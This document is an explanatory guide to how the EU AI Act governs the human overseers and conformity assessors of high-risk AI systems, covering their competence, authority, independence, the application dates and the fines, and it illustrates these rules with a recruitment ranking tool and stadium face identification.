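# Qualifying the people who oversee and assess high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

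## Who oversees and who assesses high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few practices and leaves most AI systems with few duties or none. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, broadly those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The companies that provide these systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them.

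Two groups of people check on a high-risk system. Overseers monitor it in use and can disregard, override or stop it. Assessors examine, on behalf of an assessment body, whether the system or the company that makes it meets the Act's requirements, and they do much of that work before anyone uses the system. An organisation that uses a high-risk system picks its own overseers and judges their competence itself, whereas a public authority must approve the body an assessor works for.

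Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, does not require an accredited expert. Accreditation in EU law applies to organisations, and no EU law licenses individual AI overseers. The belief that Article 14 requires such an expert comes from a common confusion between oversight and assessment.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk by two routes, the first of which is through product safety law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's copy of the provision, gives two conditions: the AI system is a safety component of a product (or is itself the product) under the EU laws in Annex I, and a third party must assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Older guides often use factory machinery, which is now a poor example because the European Union's *Regulation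 (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the machinery legislation itself will contain the AI requirements.

The second route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that sorts CVs for a recruiter, but Article 6(3) exempts software that only schedules the interviews, because that is a narrow procedural task that does not influence who gets the job.

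Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives both definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that buys a screening tool is a deployer, and one that commissions its own tool and runs it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

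Overseers come into the Act through a pair of articles, one for each party. Article 14 binds the provider, which must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it and must enable the overseer to do five things, from understanding the system's limits to halting it. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's half. Under its second paragraph, deployers must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and must give those people the necessary support. ("Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies.)

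Article 43 sets out who carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this alone, which the Act calls internal control. For some biometric systems and many products, an outside organisation called a notified body must do it.

### A recruitment tool and a face-identification system

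The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a tool that ranks job applicants. It compares CVs and other data with job descriptions or past hiring decisions, and returns scores or a list such as the top five candidates. Recruiters can review and override the result, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. So a company cannot take a ranking tool out of the high-risk category by having a person oversee it. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk tools.

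Suppose a software company makes such a tool. While designing it, the company has to work out how a recruiter will oversee the tool. It might build a screen that shows the reasons for each score, and say in the instructions that someone should read a sample of the low-ranked applications. Before the sale, the company's own staff check the tool against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives a notified body no role in this check. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (by which a provider declares that a product meets EU requirements) and registers the tool in an EU database.

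The employer then takes over. It assigns the overseers, tells applicants that it uses a high-risk system on them, and keeps the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. If the tool will also affect existing staff, for instance in internal promotions, the employer must tell them and their representatives beforehand. It must also monitor how the tool performs. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national authority that polices products on sale. If the tool is substantially modified, the provider must put it through a new conformity assessment.

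No assessor in the sense above has to examine this tool. The recruiter whom the employer assigns to oversee it may well be the first person outside the software company to check how it behaves, so the recruiter's competence matters more than the wording of Article 26(2) alone suggests.

Face identification gets more outside scrutiny. The European Commission's *Biometrics* describes a stadium with cameras in its walls and ceilings. After an incident during a match, software compares the faces in the footage with a database to identify the offenders, while the visitors take no active part. This is remote biometric identification, which Annex III covers insofar as EU or national law permits its use. A face scanner that people step up to at the turnstile to get in and face unlock on a phone both fall outside the definition.

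The provider of the stadium system may rely on internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (European technical standards that carry legal weight) or official substitutes for them. Otherwise, a notified body's assessors examine its quality management and technical documentation. If the customer is a private stadium operator, the provider can choose any notified body with the right scope, but if the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

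Once the system is running, the operator needs overseers, as the employer did. In addition, the European Commission's *Article 14* forbids any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

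A police force that searches recorded footage for a particular suspect must also request authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority with binding powers, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The Act makes an exception for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The court or authority rules on whether the search is lawful, while assessors judge the quality of the software and the people who verify the match decide whether it is correct.

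### Accreditation, designation, notification and certification of persons

Four terms describe how somebody official, or semi-official, vouches for competence in this field. The first three apply to organisations.

A conformity assessment body is any organisation that tests, inspects or certifies against stated requirements. Each Member State has a single national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany or COFRAC in France. Accreditation is this body's formal statement that a conformity assessment body is competent for a stated activity. Accreditation alone does not entitle a conformity assessment body to assess AI systems under the Act.

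An organisation can assess high-risk AI as a notified body only after the Member State's notifying authority designates it. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other Member States, which is why these organisations are called notified bodies. The notification includes codes for the kinds of AI system the body may assess, so a body notified for medical software is not automatically allowed to assess face identification. The annex of codes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law, has separate entries for remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, and further entries for underlying technologies such as systems that process images and video.

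Certification of persons is the only one of the four that applies to an individual. It confirms that someone meets the requirements of a competence scheme, typically after training and an examination. The organisation that issues the certificate may be accredited, which probably causes some of the confusion. A recruiter it certifies can seem to be accredited too, but in EU terms only the organisation is.

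Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions a certificate, an examination, a diploma or a register of approved overseers. It seems sensible for an employer to send its recruiters on a course and keep the certificates as evidence that it took competence seriously. But the Act attaches no presumption of compliance to a personal certificate, and a recruiter without one can still be a lawful overseer. Similarly, the two-person rule requires the deployer to find two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", but no public body has to approve them.

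Other laws can require further qualifications, and Article 26(3) leaves those obligations intact. For example, a surgeon who works with an AI-assisted robot needs a licence to practise medicine. But the medical board that grants the licence has not tested whether the surgeon can tell when the robot's software is wrong.

Article 4, the Act's general provision on staff knowledge, does not fill the gap either. It requires providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to support the AI literacy of their staff. Since the 2026 amendment, its text has stated that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 26(2) kept its stricter wording, so an employer cannot use Article 4 to excuse an incompetent overseer of a high-risk system.

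### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers and deployers, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Article 43, on conformity assessment, was not postponed and has applied since that date. It has no practical effect until the new dates, because the requirements that an assessment checks and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only then. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

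| Rules or systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies; most rules on penalties | Since 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, such as recruitment tools and face identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I, such as AI in surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
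| Other existing high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The first row matters for assessors. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, but not Section 4, which contains the rules on notified bodies. Organisations can therefore apply for designation now, and Member States can grant it, more than a year before any provider needs a notified body. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws in Section A of Annex I must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

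The exemption in the last row depends on the date on which the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment tool in November 2027, it may keep selling copies in 2029 or later without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so on the wording of Article 111(2) the employers who buy those later copies have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on what authorities treat as a significant change, since vendors rarely go years without changing AI software.

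This open-ended exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. A police force's existing face-identification system has to comply by August 2030 whether or not anyone has redesigned it, while a private stadium's older system may stay outside the rules. Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as those for border control, follow a separate timetable that runs to the end of 2030.

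### Fines

Under Article 99, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, providers, deployers and notified bodies face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to a provider that fails in its obligations, a deployer that breaches Article 26, or a notified body that breaches the main rules on its competence, independence and conduct. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and since 2026 for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A business with a turnover of €5 million that puts an untrained person in charge of its recruitment tool therefore risks a fine of at most €150,000.

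Fines for supplying misleading information have a separate cap of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The cap applies to a provider that gives false answers to a notified body's assessors. Each Member State decides whether and how far its own public authorities can be fined, so the penalty for a police force with unfit overseers may differ between countries.

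The penalty rules have applied since August 2025, but a fine is possible only for breaching a duty that is already in force. Until December 2027, notified bodies are the only ones of the three whose high-risk duties can lead to a fine. Article 99 contains no separate offence for an individual overseer who approves a bad recommendation or an individual assessor who misses a defect. The Act holds the deployer or the notified body responsible, and any consequences for the person come from employment law, professional rules or the country's general law.

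## Setting the competence requirements for an overseer

Article 14(4) is the closest the EU AI Act comes to a job description for an overseer. It lists five abilities and requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to exercise them. The Act does not expressly require deployers to test their staff against the list, but it is the best starting point for a deployer that must find someone with the "necessary competence" under Article 26(2).

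### The five abilities

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much of each ability an overseer needs depends on the system. The recruitment tool that ranks job applicants is an example.

Under point (a), the overseer must understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter overseeing the ranking tool therefore has to know which parts of an application it reads, which jobs and languages the provider designed it for, and whose applications it scores less reliably. To monitor the tool, the recruiter also has to know what its results normally look like. For example, if career changers usually make up a tenth of the shortlist and disappear from it after a software update, only a recruiter who knows the earlier figure will notice.

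Under point (b), the overseer has to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. A recruiter needs to know that this tendency affects experienced people too, and needs habits that counter it, such as reading an application before looking at its score. The word "remain" suggests that the awareness should last, which a warning on the first day of training may not achieve.

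Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A score of 82 could be a percentile, a measure of similarity to past hires or an estimated chance of success, and a recruiter who confuses these will misjudge the applicant. The recruiter also has to interpret the tool's explanations correctly. If the tool gives "five years in retail" as a reason for a high score, that experience raised the score, but the job may not require it.

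Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This takes more professional knowledge than the other abilities, because a recruiter can correct a ranking sensibly only if they could have judged the applications without it. Reversal also requires knowing how to undo a decision that has already taken effect, for instance how to bring a rejected applicant back into the process. (The employer must also grant the authority and time to do so, which no amount of competence can replace.)

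Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or halting it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Even software such as a recruitment tool can do harm if it is stopped badly, so the overseer should know whether rejection e-mails will keep going out and what happens to half-processed applications.

All five abilities serve Article 14(2)'s aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. So a recruiter who can operate every function of the tool but would not recognise discrimination in its rankings lacks an essential competence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes human oversight of automated decisions as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Overseers need to know people's rights to evaluate those decisions.

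### What the provider supplies and what the deployer must find

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to describe the oversight measures under Article 14(3), whether they are built into the system or left to the deployer. The instructions must also give the system's accuracy, its known risks and the information needed to interpret its output. The deployer then chooses the people who will oversee the system. *Deployer obligations*, a page from the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR, divides the work in the same way.

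Suppose a recruiter misreads the tool's scores. If the tool displays a bare number that the instructions never explain, no reasonable amount of training would have helped, and the provider has probably failed under Articles 13 and 14. If the tool comes with a clear explanation of its scores but the employer assigned someone who never learned to read them, the employer has failed under Article 26(2). Many real cases will depend on both the provider and the employer. For example, a provider's instruction to read a sample of low-ranked applications is useless unless the employer picks someone who can recognise a good applicant among them.

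Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to state what qualifications an overseer needs. A future European standard may change this in practice. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrotechnical association VDE, the standard is expected to cover competency requirements for the deployer's overseers as part of the instructions for use. For now, a buyer who wants such a statement can ask for it in the contract.

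If the instructions named a qualification, it is unclear how far that would bind the employer. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system in accordance with the instructions, but Article 26(3), in the European Commission's copy, leaves them free to organise their own "resources and activities" when implementing the provider's oversight measures. An employer with an unusual but capable overseer could rely on that freedom, but would be wise to record why the person is suitable.

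### What "necessary competence" means

The Act does not define "necessary competence" or set a minimum qualification or pass mark. Its introductory recitals guide interpretation but create no duties. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, an overseer's competence should include "an adequate level of AI literacy", along with enough training and authority for the tasks involved. This ties the required level of competence to the task, but "adequate" is no easier to measure than "necessary".

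Commission guidelines could have helped. *Article 96* requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, among other things. Those articles include Article 14 but not Article 26, although the words "in particular" leave the Commission free to cover Article 26 too.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on either article. It issued draft guidelines in May, but *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC), describes them as help in deciding whether a system is high-risk. They do not address how to comply with the requirements for such systems, as datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out.

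There is a reasonable case for leaving the standard open. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that a checklist drawn from Article 14 could be extended indefinitely, with ever more specific entries on an overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. A company could also complete the checklist and still leave the risks in place. With an open standard, however, an employer cannot be sure it has done enough, and an authority will find it hard to show that an employer has fallen short. The sensible response is for employers to write down and justify their own requirements for each system before they choose an overseer.

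### The weaker duty of AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, used to look like a possible source of a general minimum. Its original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who deal with AI systems on their behalf. This wording referred to a level but did not say what was sufficient.

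The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026, though less than the Commission had wanted. The Commission's proposal, in a copy held by the Austrian Parliament, would have replaced the companies' duty with one for the Commission and the Member States to foster literacy, while keeping "training obligations for high-risk deployers". Under a later text from the Council of the European Union, governments and the Commission would also only have had to encourage companies to act. The final law still requires companies to support literacy, but doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

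The difference between Article 4 and Article 26(2), which the Omnibus left unchanged, matters most for a company that gives all its staff the same training. A one-hour online course might be enough under Article 4 for an office worker who uses a chatbot to draft letters. If the recruiter who oversees the ranking tool takes the same course and still cannot interpret a score, the employer has not met Article 26(2), however much support it offered.

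The new Article 4 may yet produce useful guidance for overseers. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, it requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. It also requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the Member States, to adopt recommendations with common objectives that take European competence frameworks into account. These will concern general literacy, though, so an employer would still have to add the requirements specific to its own system.

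### Automation bias as a legal requirement

Of the five abilities, awareness of automation bias has received the closest legal analysis. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the legislative history hardly explains why.

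Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provision on automation bias should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. They reject the reading that a provider need only notify overseers, for example with a sentence in the manual saying that people tend to trust machines too much. Their reason is that Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, a standard they consider meaningless if nobody assesses whether the warnings made overseers more aware of the bias.

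It is harder to say what deployers must do about automation bias. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment, as well as to interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer, as employer, controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 binds only the provider, and Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier address this gap by reading the two articles together. They argue that if Article 14 treats automation bias as a serious threat to oversight, the competence, training and support "necessary" under Article 26(2) must include help in staying aware of it, insofar as the deployer controls the causes.

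They call this reading plausible but not certain. An employer facing a fine could argue that lawmakers put the duty in the provider's article and left it out of the deployer's. No court is likely to settle this soon, because the duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Employers should plan on the stricter reading, since it is hard to call someone a competent overseer if they accept every score without thinking.

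Enforcement will be difficult on either reading, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves bias, which shows up as a pattern across many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that courts will soon have a reliable standard test. They expect parties to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers learned about the bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. An employer therefore has good reason to keep its training materials and decision logs, although logs that show a recruiter approving 200 rankings in ten minutes will count against it.

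Overseers can also trust a system too little. People sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a narrow focus on automation bias may encourage overseers to correct outputs that were right, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. They would prefer harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the law covers other biases as well. For an employer, how often a recruiter overrides the tool is therefore a poor measure of competence unless someone checks whether the overrides were correct.

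### Spain's guide to human oversight

The most concrete official advice so far comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). Its guide is based on a pilot regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies work with the authorities on compliance. The guide is not binding, and the December 2025 version predates the Digital Omnibus.

In its guide, AESIA recommends training for everyone who works with the system. The training should cover the design measures taken to meet the Act's requirements, the interfaces for monitoring the system, and the organisation's governance and risk management. An evaluation should follow to check that people have absorbed the material. In the guide's example of a smart insulin pump, doctors and technicians must be able to understand, use and supervise the system and manage its health risks. AESIA advises particular care whenever there is a new version of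 the data or the model.

The guide proposes a "forced error" mode to counter automation bias. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it for testing and training. The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer studies how people respond. For example, the system might show a doctor an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. The mode should run only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could harm a patient.

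AESIA also recommends that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate each action before it takes effect. It considers reviewing actions afterwards poorly suited to these systems because the harm may be hard to reverse. The timing of review affects which skills an overseer needs. An official who approves each grant of family aid must be able to assess a family's circumstances, whereas someone who reviews a month of completed decisions must be good at finding patterns in data.

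The guide does not suggest a syllabus, a number of training hours or a passing score. It ends with a list of 32 items of documentation for providers and deployers, from user manuals to a description of the system's level of autonomy. None records what an individual overseer has learned or how they did in the evaluation, so a deployer that wants to prove an overseer's competence will have to create its own record.

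### Draft standards and a research framework

European standards bodies are drafting a standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The draft came out on 7 August 2026 and the German public enquiry ran until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, DIN. The standard was still unfinished later that month, according to the European Parliament's research service. Following a draft does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

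The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement on the British standards body BSI's page *AI trustworthiness framework*. These are mostly providers, so employers looking for a staffing standard are not its main audience.

DIN sells the draft for more than €100 but publishes its table of contents for free. The contents include separate headings for "Awareness of automation bias", "Testing for automation bias" and "Training material for designated persons" ("designated persons" is the draft's term for overseers), as well as headings on overload and on the review of oversight assignments. Only one heading mentions competency, and it concerns the people who review biometric identifications. If the draft contains the general competency requirements that VDE expected in February, they have no heading of their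 own.

A separate international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is in preparation. It went to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025, and the German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026. The draft offers guidance to organisations of every type throughout an AI system's life cycle. Following an international standard does not in itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

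Standards bodies can write competence standards for individuals. CEN has drafted one, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), and its public enquiry closed in December 2025. AI ethicists are currently closer to having a European competence standard than the overseers the Act requires.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a 2025 seminar of specialists in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which requires an organisation to designate and train people for it. Overseers' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour must fit the particular oversight task, so the framework does not offer a single profile for all overseers.

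Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer might watch for a decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining. These roles require different expertise, so even a skilled radiologist may be unable to detect a slow statistical drift. The framework also sets out three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the AI than either the person or the AI could alone. An employer should decide which of these it expects, because an overseer who can take over from a failed system may still miss a plausible but wrong recommendation.

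The framework is a proposal from experts and does not show that overseers chosen this way perform better. Its main use to an employer is the order of work it implies, which is to define the oversight task before deciding who is competent to do it.

### A competence profile for a recruitment tool

Suppose a retail chain uses the ranking tool to hire store managers. Each round attracts 400 applications, and the tool proposes 40 people for interview. In its instructions, the provider asks the chain to check the proposed 40, read a sample of the other applications, compare the selection rates of men and women, and stop the tool if its rankings look wrong. The chain could turn those tasks into the following profile. No authority prescribes it, and another employer might reasonably choose differently.

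| Area | What the overseer must know or be able to do | Evidence the employer could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | What a store manager does; which experience matters for the job; how to rank applications without the tool | Record of hiring for similar posts; a batch of 20 applications ranked without scores, compared with an experienced colleague's ranking |
| System knowledge | What the score measures and leaves out; where the tool is less accurate; what the latest update changed | Answers to questions on the instructions for use, repeated after each important update |
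| Legal knowledge | The basics of discrimination and data protection law; what the chain must tell applicants; when it must suspend the tool; when to ask a lawyer | Course record; written answers to several realistic cases |
| Skills | Judge an application before seeing its score; correct wrong rankings and leave right ones alone; give reasons; stop the tool safely | Results of an exercise with planted errors; a sample of past decisions with reasons; a rehearsal of the shutdown |

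The domain row comes first because domain knowledge takes longest to teach. A new recruiter can learn what a score means in an afternoon, but learning to recognise a promising store manager takes much longer. Years of service alone are weak evidence of this skill, since someone may have spent them approving other people's shortlists. The blind ranking is more informative, but experienced recruiters also disagree with each other, so the chain should ask the candidate to explain any large differences rather than count each one as a mistake.

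Comparing selection rates takes both legal knowledge and numeracy. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats the process as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get an interview. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold.

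A competent overseer would investigate without jumping to a conclusion. With so few applicants, one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and been invited at these same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap. The provider's threshold also does not decide the legal question. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the overseer must look to EU non-discrimination law, which relies less on fixed statistical limits and more on context. A process can therefore pass the 80% test and still be unlawful, for example because the tool gives lower scores to applicants who took parental leave. The recruiter does not have to settle such a case alone, but must recognise that it needs a lawyer.

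Data protection law belongs in the profile for a similar reason. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In SCHUFA, a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even where a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The recruiter should understand that a decision may still count as automated even if they sign off the tool's list.

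For the skills row, the chain could ask the provider for a forced-error mode of the kind AESIA describes, or prepare a set of old applications with some scores altered. The set should include enough correct rankings that a recruiter cannot do well by rejecting everything. The chain also has to set its own pass mark, and should do so before anyone takes the test.

One person may not meet the whole profile. The chain could have an experienced recruiter check individual applications and a data analyst compare selection rates after each round, as long as both know who may stop the tool. It should also review the profile when the tool or its use changes. A new software version can make the overseer's knowledge of the system out of date, and if the chain starts using the tool to hire warehouse staff, a recruiter who only knows how to hire store managers may no longer be the right overseer.

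## Giving an overseer authority, independence and time

A recruiter can meet the full competence profile and still be unable to oversee the ranking tool, because the employer decides what the recruiter may change and how much time they have. In Poland's public employment service between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to override it. But according to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, and better training would have done little for advisers under such a ban.

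Article 26(2) of the AI Act covers this side of oversight with the words "authority" and "necessary support". The Act defines neither.

### What an overseer needs besides competence

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a useful account of what those words should cover. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer can achieve this only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

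Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A recruiter who can click "reject this ranking" has no causal power if the software sends the original shortlist to the store anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Severe tiredness can take it away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

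Competence is not on the list because it affects oversight through the other conditions. A competent recruiter is more likely to notice a bad ranking, stay attentive and use their powers well.

The table applies the four conditions to the recruitment tool and matches them to the wording of Article 26(2).

| Condition | What the employer has to provide | Closest words in Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
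| Causal power | Software permissions to change a ranking or stop the tool; a rule against quietly restoring the original ranking | "authority" |
| Epistemic access | The full applications, the instructions for use, past selection rates, an expert to ask | "competence", "training" and "necessary support" |
| Self-control | Enough time for each application, breaks, no second job during the review | "necessary support" |
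| Fitting intentions | Targets and bonuses that do not reward agreement with the tool | None directly; arguably "necessary support" |

The last two rows go further than Sterz and colleagues, who connect Article 26(2) only with causal power and epistemic access. They find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law regulates conduct rather than motives. Laux and Ruschemeier's approach of reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14 favours a broad meaning of "support", because a recruiter who has no time to read the applications cannot oversee the tool effectively. An employer could still argue that "support" means only a help desk and a manual.

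Authority is easier to prove if it is in writing. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that the overseer's task description state that they may override the system. It also recommends a formal "stop-the-line" power that lets an overseer who suspects a systemic problem halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not test compliance with the AI Act, but a private employer could copy both points into a job description.

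### Independence inside the employer's own organisation

The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, but it has no general independence rule for overseers, who are usually the deployer's own staff. EU law does protect some employees who check on their employer. Under the GDPR, for example, a company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An employer can voluntarily give an overseer similar protection.

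The deployer could start by promising that nobody will suffer for overriding the tool. According to the EDPS, overseers can use their powers only if they fear no consequences, explicit or implicit, and one reason they hesitate is that the system may later turn out to have been right. In a recruitment team, the consequences may be as mild as an annoyed manager or a delayed hiring round.

Paperwork can also act as a penalty for overriding the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify changing it. The EDPS checklist nevertheless recommends recording and analysing all overrides, and an auditor would want those records. The employer can keep them and still reduce the penalty's effect by also asking the recruiter to justify a random sample of accepted rankings, so that agreeing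 is not always easier.

Targets can weaken oversight more than paperwork does. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many approved them without a proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS uses the case to illustrate a failure of fitting intentions, since the staff could in theory have understood and overridden the results. A retail chain would create a similar incentive if it paid its recruiters a bonus for filling posts quickly.

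A quota of overrides would be no better, because recruiters would change good rankings to meet it. The EDPS checklist lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator. Using that figure to decide when to look into a team's work is safer than setting a target for it.

The reporting line matters because one person often has two jobs. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. These jobs conflict if the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. The chain could let the recruiter report oversight problems to its compliance department instead of to the head of recruitment, who wants the stores staffed before Christmas. The EDPS checklist recommends a documented way to settle disagreements between overseers, or between an overseer and a highly confident system, with senior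 management as the last resort, but it does not call for a separate reporting line.

None of this makes an employee fully independent. The EDPS cites experiments by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, set in human resources and lending. Participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit, so outside audits should cover the overseers' work as well as the software. The EDPS also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate people through supervisory roles and have several people decide together, on the assumption that any single overseer may be biased or mistaken. A small firm with one recruiter can't do either and may have to rely on the outside audit.

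### Blame without control

An overseer who cannot change anything may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. Critics call such an overseer a "liability sponge", meaning a person who absorbs responsibility for failures that other people caused.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink argues in a book chapter on Article 14 (summarised by Leiden University, 2026) that effective oversight depends on the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and the environment in which they work. Fink also warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. If the recruiter's signature does not improve the shortlist, its main effect may be to identify someone to hold liable when a rejected applicant sues.

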